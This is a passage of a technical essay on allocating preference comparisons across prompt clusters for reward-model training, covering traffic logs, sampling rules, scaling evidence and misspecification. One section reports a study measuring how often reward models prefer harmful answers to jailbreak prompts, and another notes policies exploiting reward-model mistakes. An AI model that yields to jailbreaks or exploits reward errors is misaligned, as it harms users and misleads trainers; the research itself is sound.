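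Traffic also responds to what the developer releases. After OpenAI launched a new image model in April 2026, the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A release can also move use to a product outside the log. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is probably moving technical work to coding agents. Part of the fall in ChatGPT's technical share may therefore come from people who write more code with AI than before, but in a product that ChatGPT's log doesn't cover. If the same reward model also trains the agent, it would be a mistake to respond to that fall by collecting fewer comparisons on code.

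The most serious problem is that people may stop asking for what the model does badly. Suppose users send 500 requests a month in each of two clusters, and the model fails on 10% of them in the first and 40% in the second. If half of all failures lead to one fewer request the following month, the first cluster has 368 requests after six months and the second has 131. The second cluster's share of traffic has fallen from 50% to 26%, so traffic-proportional sampling roughly halves its comparisons, although it needs them more. With fewer comparisons, the reward model is likely to improve more slowly there, which drives more users away.

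None of these usage studies measures that loop directly, but there are signs of it. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers may be using Claude for other things, since many respondents named judgement and management among the abilities that AI lacks. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the task, country and other factors. It also warns that the data don't include users who had already left.

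Other user behaviour counteracts this loop. A user who gets a bad answer may rephrase the question three times, which temporarily raises the cluster's message count. Users also try new kinds of task over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds as in their first weeks. The loop is most likely to hurt clusters where people can easily recognise a bad answer and go elsewhere. Where they can't recognise one, as with much medical or legal advice, traffic may hold up however poor the answers are.

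### Privacy

Measuring traffic requires much less access to private text than building a preference dataset from it. OpenAI produces its usage figures by removing personal details from each message, separating the message from the user's account and having a language model label it. It then adds calibrated random noise to the published totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can infer from them whether a particular person's messages are in the data. The noise matters most for small clusters, since an error of 50 requests is 0.5% of a cluster of 10,000 but 50% of a cluster of 100.

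A preference dataset needs the text of its prompts, because an annotator has to read a prompt to judge the answers. Removing personal details can spoil prompts that depend on them, such as a request to reply to a difficult letter from a landlord or to explain test results. Using an AI annotator reduces the number of people who see the text, but the prompt still ends up in the training data. If people with sensitive questions opt out of training more often than others, the remaining prompts will underrepresent those questions.

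A developer can avoid some privacy problems by using the logs only to measure each kind of prompt's share of traffic, and then having paid writers or a language model write new prompts in the same proportions. However, these prompts may be tidier than real ones, without the misspellings, gaps in context and half-explained problems that make real prompts hard to answer.

### A biased measurement against a guess

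Despite these faults, a developer has reason to use the logs rather than set the shares by judgement, because the developer can calculate limits on the logs' errors. If a fifth of use lies outside the frame and technical help is 4.6% of what lies inside, its true share must be between 3.7% and 23.7%. That range is wide, but it rules out the belief that most use is for code. Intuition about a product's users can be far off. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming and self-expression were both relatively small parts of ChatGPT use, while practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80%.

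Even a fairly inaccurate log can be much closer to the true traffic shares than an equal split is. In the four-cluster example, the true shares are 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%. If a biased log put them at 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, its errors would add up to 20 percentage points, compared with 90 for an equal split. This comparison counts against the equal split only as an estimate of traffic, and a developer who uses it to protect small clusters isn't trying to estimate traffic.

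Developers can also narrow the gaps by combining logs from chat, enterprise and agent products, each weighted by its estimated share of total use, and by surveying users about what they have given up asking for. Weighting can't make up for prompts that are missing entirely. If a log contains no prompts from teenagers, for example, the developer has to find or write them.

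## How many comparisons each cluster should get

Once a developer has clusters and a rough estimate of each one's traffic share, the best way to divide the comparison budget depends on whether the comparisons will measure a reward model or train one. Dividing the budget in proportion to traffic is usually close to ideal for measuring average performance. For training, theory tends to favour a split somewhere between proportional and equal.

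### Neyman's rule for measuring an average

Suppose a developer already has a reward model and wants to know how often it disagrees with annotators across all use. The usual estimate takes the disagreement rate in a sample from each cluster, multiplies it by the cluster's traffic share and adds up the results. If n_k comparisons come from cluster k, and S_k is the standard deviation of the outcome within it, the variance of the estimate is

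V = Σ γ_k² S_k² / n_k

(Survey texts write W_k for the share γ_k.) In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the split that makes V as small as possible for a fixed total n. One more comparison in cluster k reduces V by about γ_k² S_k² / n_k². If this reduction were larger in one cluster than in another, the developer could lower V by moving a comparison there, so at the best split the reductions are all equal. That makes γ_k S_k / n_k the same in every cluster, which gives Neyman allocation:

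n_k = n · γ_k S_k / Σ_j γ_j S_j

When the spread S is the same in every cluster, it cancels, and each cluster's share of the comparisons equals its share of traffic. In the four-cluster example with S = 1, V is 1/n under the traffic rule and 2.22/n under the uniform rule. The uniform rule would need about 22,000 comparisons to measure the average as precisely as the traffic rule does with 10,000.

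Differences in spread seldom change the allocation much. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate e, S is √(e(1 − e)), which is 0.3 at a rate of 10% and never exceeds 0.5. If the reward model disagreed with annotators half the time in cluster 4 and 10% of the time elsewhere, Neyman's rule would assign 166 of the 10,000 comparisons to cluster 4 instead of 100. Equal shares would be right only if S were 70 times as large in cluster 4 as in cluster 1, which would require a disagreement rate in cluster 1 of about one in 20,000 or lower.

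Labelling costs can differ between clusters too. If a comparison in cluster k costs c_k and the developer has a fixed sum to spend, the same argument applied to each dollar gives

n_k ∝ γ_k S_k / √c_k

If cluster 4 needs a specialist who charges nine times the ordinary rate, then relative to the other clusters it gets a third as many comparisons and three times as much money as it would at the ordinary rate.

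### The rule for learning

A training set has a different job, which is to reduce the reward model's errors, and each extra example usually reduces them by less than the one before. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a model's error on group k with a power law:

error_k ≈ σ_k² n_k^(−p) + τ_k² n^(−q) + δ_k

Here σ_k is a constant for the group, not the logistic function of earlier formulas. The first term shrinks as the developer adds examples from that group. The second shrinks as the developer adds examples from any group, and the third is error that more data can't remove.

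The paper derives these terms for a simple case, a linear regression in which two groups share their slopes but have separate intercepts. Examples from both groups help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept, which adds a term proportional to 1/n_k to that group's error. In a reward model, an intercept for each cluster would cancel out of every comparison, so the cluster-specific part must be something that distinguishes two answers to the same prompt, such as how much annotators value brevity in answers about code.

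The average error across traffic is Σ γ_k error_k, and only the first term in each cluster's error depends on how the developer splits a fixed budget. One more comparison in cluster k reduces the average by about p γ_k σ_k² n_k^(−(p+1)). Making these reductions equal gives

α_k = (γ_k σ_k²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_j (γ_j σ_j²)^(1/(p+1))

If all clusters are equally hard to learn, so that σ² is the same in each, this is a power allocation with power 1/(p+1). The power is 1/2 when p = 1 and 2/3 when p = 0.5. It approaches 1, the traffic rule, as p approaches 0, and approaches 0, the uniform rule, only when p is very large. If the labelling cost c_k differs between clusters, γ_k σ_k² / c_k replaces γ_k σ_k².

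The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the best split is the same for 1,000 comparisons as for 100,000. This holds only if every cluster has the same exponent p. If the exponents differ, the benefit of extra data shrinks more slowly in clusters with smaller exponents, so their share should grow with the budget.

Neyman's rule and the learning rule differ because small clusters matter more in training than in measurement. When a developer measures an average, estimates that are too high in some clusters partly cancel estimates that are too low in others. The variance of the total therefore contains the square of each cluster's traffic share, so a cluster with 1% of traffic has a weight of only 0.0001. In training, the share isn't squared, because a bad judgement about a recipe doesn't offset one about a contract. A cluster with 1% of traffic therefore contributes 1% of its error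 rate to the average.

Rolf and colleagues derive Neyman's allocation for estimating the loss of a fixed model and the flatter allocation for training. A developer who follows this reasoning would build the test set close to traffic and the training set further from it.

Survey statisticians face a similar choice when one survey has to serve both a country and its regions. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe a method by Longford that minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the regional and national estimates. Each region's weight is its population raised to a power between 0 and 2. If we ignore the national estimate and each region's error is S²/n_k, the best sample size n_k is proportional to S times the population raised to half that power. A power of 2 gives Neyman's rule, and a power of 1 gives the square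 root of population, as the learning rule does at p = 1.

### The running example

If σ² = 1 in all four clusters and p = 1, the uniform and traffic rules have the same average error, counting only the part that depends on the split. The uniform rule gives each cluster n/4 comparisons and an error of 4/n, so the average is 4/n. Under the traffic rule, cluster k has an error of 1/(γ_k n), which contributes 1/n to the average after multiplying by γ_k, and the four contributions add up to 4/n. With K clusters, both rules give K/n, however uneven the traffic. The square-root rule does better, with an average of 2.68/n in the four-cluster example.

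At p = 0.5, errors shrink at the same rate as a standard error, as in the earlier calculation of how often annotators prefer the longer answer. The table shows how 10,000 comparisons would be divided among the clusters for different values of p.

| Power of traffic share | Comparisons in clusters 1 to 4 | Average error | Error in cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (traffic-proportional) | 7,000 / 2,500 / 400 / 100 | 0.0164 | 0.100 |
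| 2/3 (optimum for the average) | 5,846 / 2,943 / 867 / 344 | 0.0157 | 0.054 |
| 1/2 | 5,112 / 3,055 / 1,222 / 611 | 0.0159 | 0.040 |
| 1/3 | 4,278 / 3,036 / 1,648 / 1,038 | 0.0165 | 0.031 |
| 0 (cluster-uniform) | 2,500 / 2,500 / 2,500 / 2,500 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |

The average error barely changes over the first four rows, while the error in cluster 4, the rarest, falls by more than two-thirds. A developer can therefore move from the traffic rule to a power of 1/3 with almost no increase in average error. Moving on to the uniform rule reduces cluster 4's error by another third but raises the average by about a fifth.

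When clusters differ in size, the traffic rule has a lower average error than the uniform rule if p is between 0 and 1, and a higher one if p is above 1. The average error is n^(−p) Σ γ_k^(1−p) under the traffic rule and n^(−p) K^p under the uniform rule. When p is between 0 and 1, the function x^(1−p) is concave (it flattens as x grows), so its sum over K shares that add up to 1 is largest, at K^p, when the shares are equal. When p is above 1, the function is convex, and K^p is the smallest value of the sum instead. At p = 2 in the running example, the traffic rule's average error is about eight times the uniform rule's.

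Which rule has the lower average error can also depend on how difficult each cluster is to learn. At p = 1, the traffic rule's average error is the sum of the σ² values divided by n, and the uniform rule's is K times their traffic-weighted average divided by n. The uniform rule therefore has the lower error if the rare clusters are harder to learn than the common ones, and the higher error if they are easier. Traffic logs alone can't show which clusters are harder, because they count requests and don't record how many comparisons a reward model needs to handle them.

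Difficulty also matters to a developer who wants the lowest possible error in the worst-served cluster. That requires equal errors across clusters, with n_k proportional to σ_k^(2/p), which matches the uniform rule only if the clusters are equally hard. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* criticises equal allocation on similar grounds, for ignoring all differences between areas.

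The rules differ more when there are many clusters. Suppose 400 clusters follow Zipf's law, with the second largest getting half the traffic of the largest, the third largest a third, and so on. At p = 0.5 with 10,000 comparisons, the average error is 0.200 under the uniform rule, 0.150 under the traffic rule and 0.133 at the optimum. But the smallest cluster gets about four comparisons under the traffic rule, nine at the optimum and 25 under the uniform rule. A smooth power law is unlikely to hold for such small numbers. Rolf and colleagues assume it only above a minimum group size, which they set between 50 and 2,500 for their own data. A developer with hundreds of clusters should probably merge the small ones before using the formula.

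### Power allocation and temperature sampling

Survey statisticians adopted the intermediate rule long before reward models existed. In 1988 Bankier proposed power allocations for surveys that need reliable figures both for a whole country and for areas of very different sizes. The choice of power determines how much accuracy the national figure loses to make the small-area figures more accurate. Molefe and Clark found that when both kinds of estimate matter, an optimised allocation has a lower combined error than either proportional or equal allocation. They also consider power allocation with an optimised power.

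An exact optimum in such problems sometimes gives the smallest areas no sample, because a composite estimate can use the national average. Similarly, if a cluster's own comparisons don't help, so that σ_k = 0, the learning rule gives it none, and the model has to learn what it can from other clusters. That is risky when σ_k is estimated from little data. A power allocation with a power below 1 always gives a small cluster some comparisons, and usually a larger share than its share of traffic.

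Developers of multilingual models use the same rule under the name temperature sampling. A language with a share γ_k of the available text appears in training with probability

α_k = γ_k^(1/T) / Σ_j γ_j^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 samples languages in proportion to their data, 2 gives the square-root rule, and a very high temperature samples all languages almost equally. Raising the temperature also repeats text from small languages many times in training, since no more of it may be available. A developer who buys preference comparisons can avoid this repetition by labelling new prompts, as long as the small cluster contains enough of them.

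Drawing equally from k-means clusters in d dimensions gives the power d/(d+2), which equals the learning rule's 1/(p+1) when p = 2/d. They match because, in a region of fixed volume, the average squared distance from a prompt to its nearest centre shrinks as the number of centres raised to −2/d. If a reward model's error on a prompt grew with the squared distance to the nearest labelled prompt, equal draws from k-means clusters would already give roughly the best split for average error, and applying another power to those clusters would move the sample too far from traffic. The correct power therefore depends on how the developer made the clusters, and it makes sense to apply it to the traffic share of broad subjects rather than to the output of a clustering run.

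### What happened on five real datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested their law on five prediction tasks, each with two groups. They kept the size of the training set fixed, varied the split from all of one group to all of the other, and measured the error in each group. They used extra runs with training sets of other sizes to estimate the exponents, allowing a different p for each group.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Fitted exponent p for each group |
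|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: does the pictured thing travel by air or land? | animals, vehicles | 0.47, 0.54 |
| ISIC: is a skin lesion malignant? | patients aged 55 and over, under 55 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads: what rating goes with a book review? | history, fantasy | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Mooc: will an online student earn a certificate? | at most secondary education, more | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Adult: is a person's income above $50,000? | women, men | 0.02, 0.21 |

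All these exponents are well below 1, and for exponents below 1 the traffic rule gives a lower average error than the uniform rule if the groups are equally hard. In the running example with p = 0.2, the traffic rule's average error is 0.3% above the optimum, compared with 12% for the uniform rule. In the three datasets without images, the term for total data was also larger and shrank faster than the term for a group's own data, so examples from either group produced much of the learning.

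The estimates are imprecise, and the paper warns against reading much into individual values. The fitted σ for the fantasy reviews, for example, is 0.62 with a standard error of 0.69. A small exponent can also mean that the own-group term barely changes over the range tested, which makes it hard to distinguish from irreducible error.

Average error stayed nearly flat across a wide middle range of splits in all five datasets, as it does across most of the powers in the running example. On CIFAR-4 it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and on ISIC only when older patients made up less than 20%. Error within each group often changed a lot over that middle range. A developer can therefore often choose a split that helps one group without raising average error much, but one group may also have poor results under a split with low average error.

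Rolf and colleagues also tried to compensate for a poor split by importance weighting the examples or by minimising the error of the worst group. Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent, but neither helped as much as a better split, and they helped less once the split was good. Importance weighting made little difference on the Mooc and Adult datasets and increased the error on Goodreads.

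In another experiment, they drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each Goodreads genre, fitted the law to it, and picked the split that the law predicted would give the lowest error in the worse-off genre. On new samples of up to eight times the pilot's size, this split beat both equal and proportional splits on the worse-off genre without increasing the average error. But the recommendations were unstable, and for the largest sample, one genre's recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilots. The results were still tolerable because average error changes so little with the split, but a developer with dozens of clusters, and less pilot data in each, should expect even noisier recommendations.

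The law also assumes that more data from one group never harms another. In another test on the skin images, a model trained without one study of 7,401 harmless lesions did better on the other studies than a model trained on everything (0.905 against 0.890, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A developer who followed a law of this form would never remove a cluster to improve results on the others.

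None of these models is a reward model. They learn from labels instead of comparisons, and most are small by current standards. Two groups also can't represent hundreds of clusters. A developer who wants to use the learning rule needs to know how quickly reward models improve with more comparisons.

### How fast reward models learn

Published measurements of this don't give the exponent p, because they vary the size of the whole dataset instead of one cluster's share, and several measure something other than loss. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for example, fits power laws to a reward model's loss against model size and computing power, not the number of comparisons.

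Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early attempt to measure how the number of comparisons affects a reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators so that they could generate as many labels as they needed. Reward models of every size they tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more. They found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't raise the final reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Repeating a small cluster's comparisons is therefore probably a poor substitute for collecting more.

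The threshold of 2,000 probably doesn't apply to each cluster separately, because a reward model can use what it learns from one cluster in another, and current base models are far stronger than those of 2022. If it did, a reward model trained under the traffic rule would be close to chance on clusters 3 and 4 of the running example. The threshold is still a reason to doubt that a power law holds all the way down to 100 comparisons.

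Above the threshold, accuracy seems to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the fit

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

for a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons about helpfulness. With natural logarithms, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. The same formula didn't carry over to a dataset of comparisons between summaries.

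If accuracy in cluster k grew as b log n_k, sampling in proportion to traffic would maximize average accuracy. One more comparison in cluster k would add γ_k b / n_k to the average, and these gains are equal across clusters when n_k is proportional to γ_k. The learning rule gives the same split as p approaches 0. With b = 0.015, switching the running example from the traffic rule to the uniform one would lower accuracy by 1.5 points in cluster 1, raise it by 2.7 in cluster 3 and by 4.8 in cluster 4, and reduce the average by 0.9. These figures probably overstate the changes, because the fitted slope includes what each kind of prompt gains from data on the others.

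*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward it achieved. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 80.3% for the square root of the number of comparisons. If the square root of the logarithm also described growth within each cluster of the running example, the split with the highest average reward would give cluster 4 about 130 comparisons instead of 100.

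Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the distance a developer lets the language model move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that distance, the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If this applies to each cluster separately, a limit that suits cluster 1, with 7,000 comparisons, would be too loose for cluster 4, with 100. Raising cluster 4's share would then have a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure.

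The slope b is unlikely to be the same in every cluster. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how much accuracy rose with each doubling of four public preference datasets. The gain was largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7% depending on the model, and larger reward models gained less. With unequal slopes, the logarithmic law makes n_k proportional to γ_k b_k, so if two clusters have equal traffic but each doubling helps twice as much in one, that cluster should get twice as many comparisons. The same study found that adding data from a given dataset often didn't improve performance on RewardBench and sometimes reduced it. Ten thousand comparisons from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from the HH-RLHF dataset. A small set of the right comparisons can therefore be more useful than a much larger set of others, which favours giving some clusters more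 than their traffic share, though not necessarily the rare ones.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found even larger differences between kinds of judgement. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. With more data, loss fell as a power law on tests of spotting flawed answers. On questions with a correct answer, it fell consistently only for the largest model, and on tests of people's subjective preferences it didn't fall. A single exponent for every cluster can't describe these results. One reason for the lack of improvement on the subjective tests may be that forum voters favour different qualities from the ones those tests measure. If so, more votes wouldn't help, however the developer split them between clusters.

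Evidence from the same project suggests that subject matters less than one might expect. A model trained only on pairs from the forum's mathematics board predicted people's choices in Chatbot Arena as well as one trained on the whole forum (62.9% against 62.8%), and came within two points of it on two broader tests. In the learning rule, this means that most of what these models learned was in the shared term, which doesn't depend on how the pairs are split between subjects. Accuracy did depend on answer length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. More data therefore helped most with comparisons that went against the common pattern, which can occur in topic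 clusters of any size.

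## How the mix of prompts changes the fitted reward model

When data is limited, each cluster's share of the prompts affects how precisely the reward model learns the preferences in that cluster. With unlimited data, any mix that covers every cluster leads to the same fitted preferences, provided the model can represent the true preferences in all clusters at once. A model that can't is called misspecified. Its fit is a compromise between clusters, and those that supply more comparisons have more influence on it, even with unlimited data.

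### When the mix affects only precision

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrote the Bradley–Terry loss in a form that separates the two cases. Take two answers, a and b, to a prompt x. Let w be the share of the dataset's comparisons that are between these two answers, p the true chance that an annotator prefers a, and q the chance the reward model predicts. With unlimited data, minimising the loss is the same as minimising

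Σ w(x, a, b) · KL(p ‖ q)

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs of answers. Each KL term is zero when the prediction equals the true chance and positive otherwise. If some setting of the model's parameters makes every term zero, that setting minimises the sum whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. A cluster with no comparisons has a weight of zero, so the data don't constrain the model's predictions there.

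This argument holds only if the developer chooses prompts without looking at the labels. Taking half of the medical prompts and a tenth of the cooking ones changes w but doesn't change p, because an annotator's chance of preferring an answer doesn't depend on how often the developer draws the prompt. Discarding comparisons according to which answer won would change p, which is harder to correct.

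Even when every mix has the same limit, some need more data to approach it. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), bounds the reward model's error on a target distribution using a quantity called connectivity. Connectivity compares how much two reward functions differ on the training comparisons with how much they differ on the target comparisons. It is the smallest ratio of the first difference to the second over all pairs of reward functions the model could represent. The error term in the bound is inversely proportional to connectivity.

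If the model can change its rewards in one cluster without affecting the others, the connectivity is the smallest ratio of sampling share to target share. In the four-cluster example, a developer who samples uniformly but whose target is the traffic distribution has a connectivity of 0.25/0.70, or 0.36, which makes the error term 2.8 times as large as it would be if they sampled in proportion to the target. A developer who samples by traffic but turns out to care equally about every cluster has a connectivity of 0.01/0.25, or 0.04, and an error term 25 times as large. These figures are worst-case bounds, since real models learn some things from one cluster that help in another. But they give a developer who is unsure of the target a reason to sample more evenly than traffic is distributed.

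### One coefficient for two clusters

A reward model that scores answers only by their length shows what happens under misspecification. Its reward is θ times the length, and in every comparison one answer is one unit longer than the other. In chat, which has 90% of traffic, the true coefficient is +1, so annotators choose the longer answer σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. In a second cluster, requests for summaries, it is −1, and they choose the longer answer 26.9% of the time. The best single θ matches the pooled rate:

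σ(θ) = α_chat × 0.731 + α_summaries × 0.269

The table shows the results for three mixes. Agreement is how often the annotator chose the answer with the higher score, with ties broken at random.

| Sampling rule | Shares (chat / summaries) | Pooled rate | Fitted θ | Agreement in chat | Agreement in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-proportional | 0.90 / 0.10 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
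| Square root of traffic | 0.75 / 0.25 | 61.6% | 0.47 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Cluster-uniform | 0.50 / 0.50 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Under proportional sampling, the model gives the higher score to the less popular answer in every comparison of summaries. Uniform sampling makes the model score both answers equally on all prompts, and agreement across all traffic falls from 68.5% to 50%. A million more comparisons would only make the estimates of the fitted values, 0.78 under proportional sampling and 0 under uniform sampling, more precise.

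The square-root rule did well when precision was the only concern, but here it lowers the coefficient without changing any rankings. Reinforcement learning would remove most of the benefit of the lower coefficient. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that with a weak penalty for drifting, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability from one answer to another. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write a long or a short summary, and the penalty β is 0.1. After ideal training, it writes the long one 99.96% of the time if θ is 0.78, and 99.1% of the time if θ is 0.47.

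Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same weakness. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits the closest reward function the language model can express, weighting each pair of answers by how often annotators compared it. In the paper's example, one prompt has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, which can raise answer 1's reward only by lowering answer 2's by the same amount, and answer 3's reward is always zero. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about −0.43, 0.43 and 0, so answer 2 correctly ranks highest. If they compare answers 1 and 3 ten times as often as either other pair, the fitted rewards become 0.40, −0.40 and 0. The best answer then ranks last, and training lowers the average true reward below its starting level. This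 happens even with unlimited data and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the data distribution is essential in determining which model DPO produces, and that this model may be very different from the one RLHF produces.

### How much flexibility helps

The conflict over length disappears if the coefficient can depend on the prompt. Let z be 1 for requests for summaries and 0 for chat, and let the reward be

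r = (θ_0 + θ_1 z) × length

The true preferences now correspond to θ_0 = 1 and θ_1 = −2, and the fitted coefficients approach these values as comparisons are added under any mix that includes both clusters. With 10,000 comparisons, the coefficient for summaries has a standard error of 0.07 under proportional sampling and 0.03 under uniform sampling, both small relative to its true value of −1. With only 100 comparisons, proportional sampling includes just ten for summaries. The standard error is then about 0.7, so the fitted coefficient could easily have the wrong sign.

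A reward model built from a language model doesn't need to be given z, because its input includes the prompt and it can learn that summaries should be short. The mix should therefore matter less as reward models become more flexible. It will still matter somewhat, since a network trained briefly on few examples may learn the common pattern and miss the exception. The *WorldPM* models' early bias towards longer answers shrank with more data, which is consistent with this.

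How a developer trains the network also limits its flexibility. Some developers freeze the language model and train only the final layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that such a model can score one answer higher even when every annotator prefers the other. The same weights determine every score gap, so the fit depends most on differences between answers that occur in many comparisons or have a large effect on the loss. The model can therefore get a unanimous preference wrong when it depends on a rarer difference. Later work extended the result to richer models. The theorem proves that these cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

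Allowing a wider range of rewards can help even without new data. Gopalan and colleagues added variables to the DPO loss so that it could fit rewards the language model can't express. Their version matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO.

### Comparing scores between clusters

Adding a constant to the rewards for all answers to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so a cluster's average reward doesn't measure how good its answers are. A developer who pools answers from all prompts and keeps the top-scoring tenth for further training may therefore be selecting answers for their cluster rather than their quality. Choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. Ideal reinforcement learning also avoids it, because a prompt's constant changes the expected reward by the same amount whatever the language model writes. A developer has to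 measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons in each cluster to find out where it performs worst.

The gaps between scores for the same prompt do have a meaning, but they depend on how the developer produced the answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* studies datasets in which the developer draws N answers, an annotator picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected one. When the rejected answer is an independent draw and there are many possible answers, the learned reward is

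r = (N − 1) log F + a constant for the prompt

where F is the fraction of answers that are no better than this one. The order of the answers is correct for every N, but the gaps grow with N. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the gap is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8. If a developer draws two answers per chat prompt and eight per coding prompt, the reward model's score gaps will be seven times as large for code, and reinforcement learning will change the model's coding answers more.

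The mix of answers can also affect a reward model's accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues varied the share of answers at different quality levels in the training data. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding high-scoring answers also lowered accuracy on school maths problems, probably because it left fewer plausible mistakes to compare with correct solutions. An experiment on the mix of prompts therefore has to use the same method of producing answers in every cluster.

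### When annotators disagree

A more flexible model can't resolve a conflict whose cause isn't in the prompt. Two people can send identical prompts and want different answers, and two annotators can be working from different instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model hidden context. They proved that if a Bradley–Terry model can give each answer any score, and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule, and the count is

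Borda(a) = the average, over the answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

At the minimum of the loss, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores put the answers in the same order as the actual win rates. In the length example, the model had no information about which cluster a prompt came from, so it ranked answers by their win rates in the pooled comparisons. Long answers won 68.5% of these and therefore ranked above short ones.

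Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and has mostly high-income users. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons. The Borda count ranks answers by average benefit when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

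Changing the mix of prompts may not make the strategy with the highest total benefit score highest. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) has an example in which a model must use the same one of three strategies on all three prompts. Strategy A is best on two prompts and worst on the third, B is worst on those two and best on the third, and C is second on all three. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A scores 4, C scores 3 and B scores 2, although C has the highest total benefit. If the third prompt makes up a share s of the data, the average scores of A, B and C are 2(1 − s), 2s and 1. A scores highest when s is below one half, B scores highest when s is above one half, and all three tie at exactly one half, so no mix makes C the sole winner.

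Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested mixing on real data. Half of the comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset come from annotators who chose the more helpful answer, and half from annotators who chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model on each half and another on both. They then recorded how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

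| Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model loses some accuracy on helpfulness and still prefers the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The researchers improved on this without changing the mix by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when annotators disagree, and judging each answer by the bottom of its range. One version preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

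Real datasets don't compare every pair equally often. When the developer draws both answers in a comparison independently from the same distribution, the Borda count weights each rival answer by how often it is drawn, so an answer's rank depends on which rivals are drawn most. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which most comparisons involve a popular answer c, and few compare a with b directly. Users disagree, so no set of scores fits all three win rates, and the reward model is less accurate on the pair {a, b}. If the language model almost never writes c and has to choose between a and b, reinforcement learning can then favour the one that is far worse for the average user. If the developer draws the two answers in a comparison in a correlated way, the loss to the average user has no upper limit.

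They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Nash learning, an alternative, doesn't fit a single score. It trains the language model to write answers that do well in direct comparisons with any rival's answers. If users would choose their least favourite answer over their favourite only 1% of the time, Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average benefit, however the developer draws the pairs. The proof treats one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover conflicts between clusters that share parameters.

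### Near-duplicate answers

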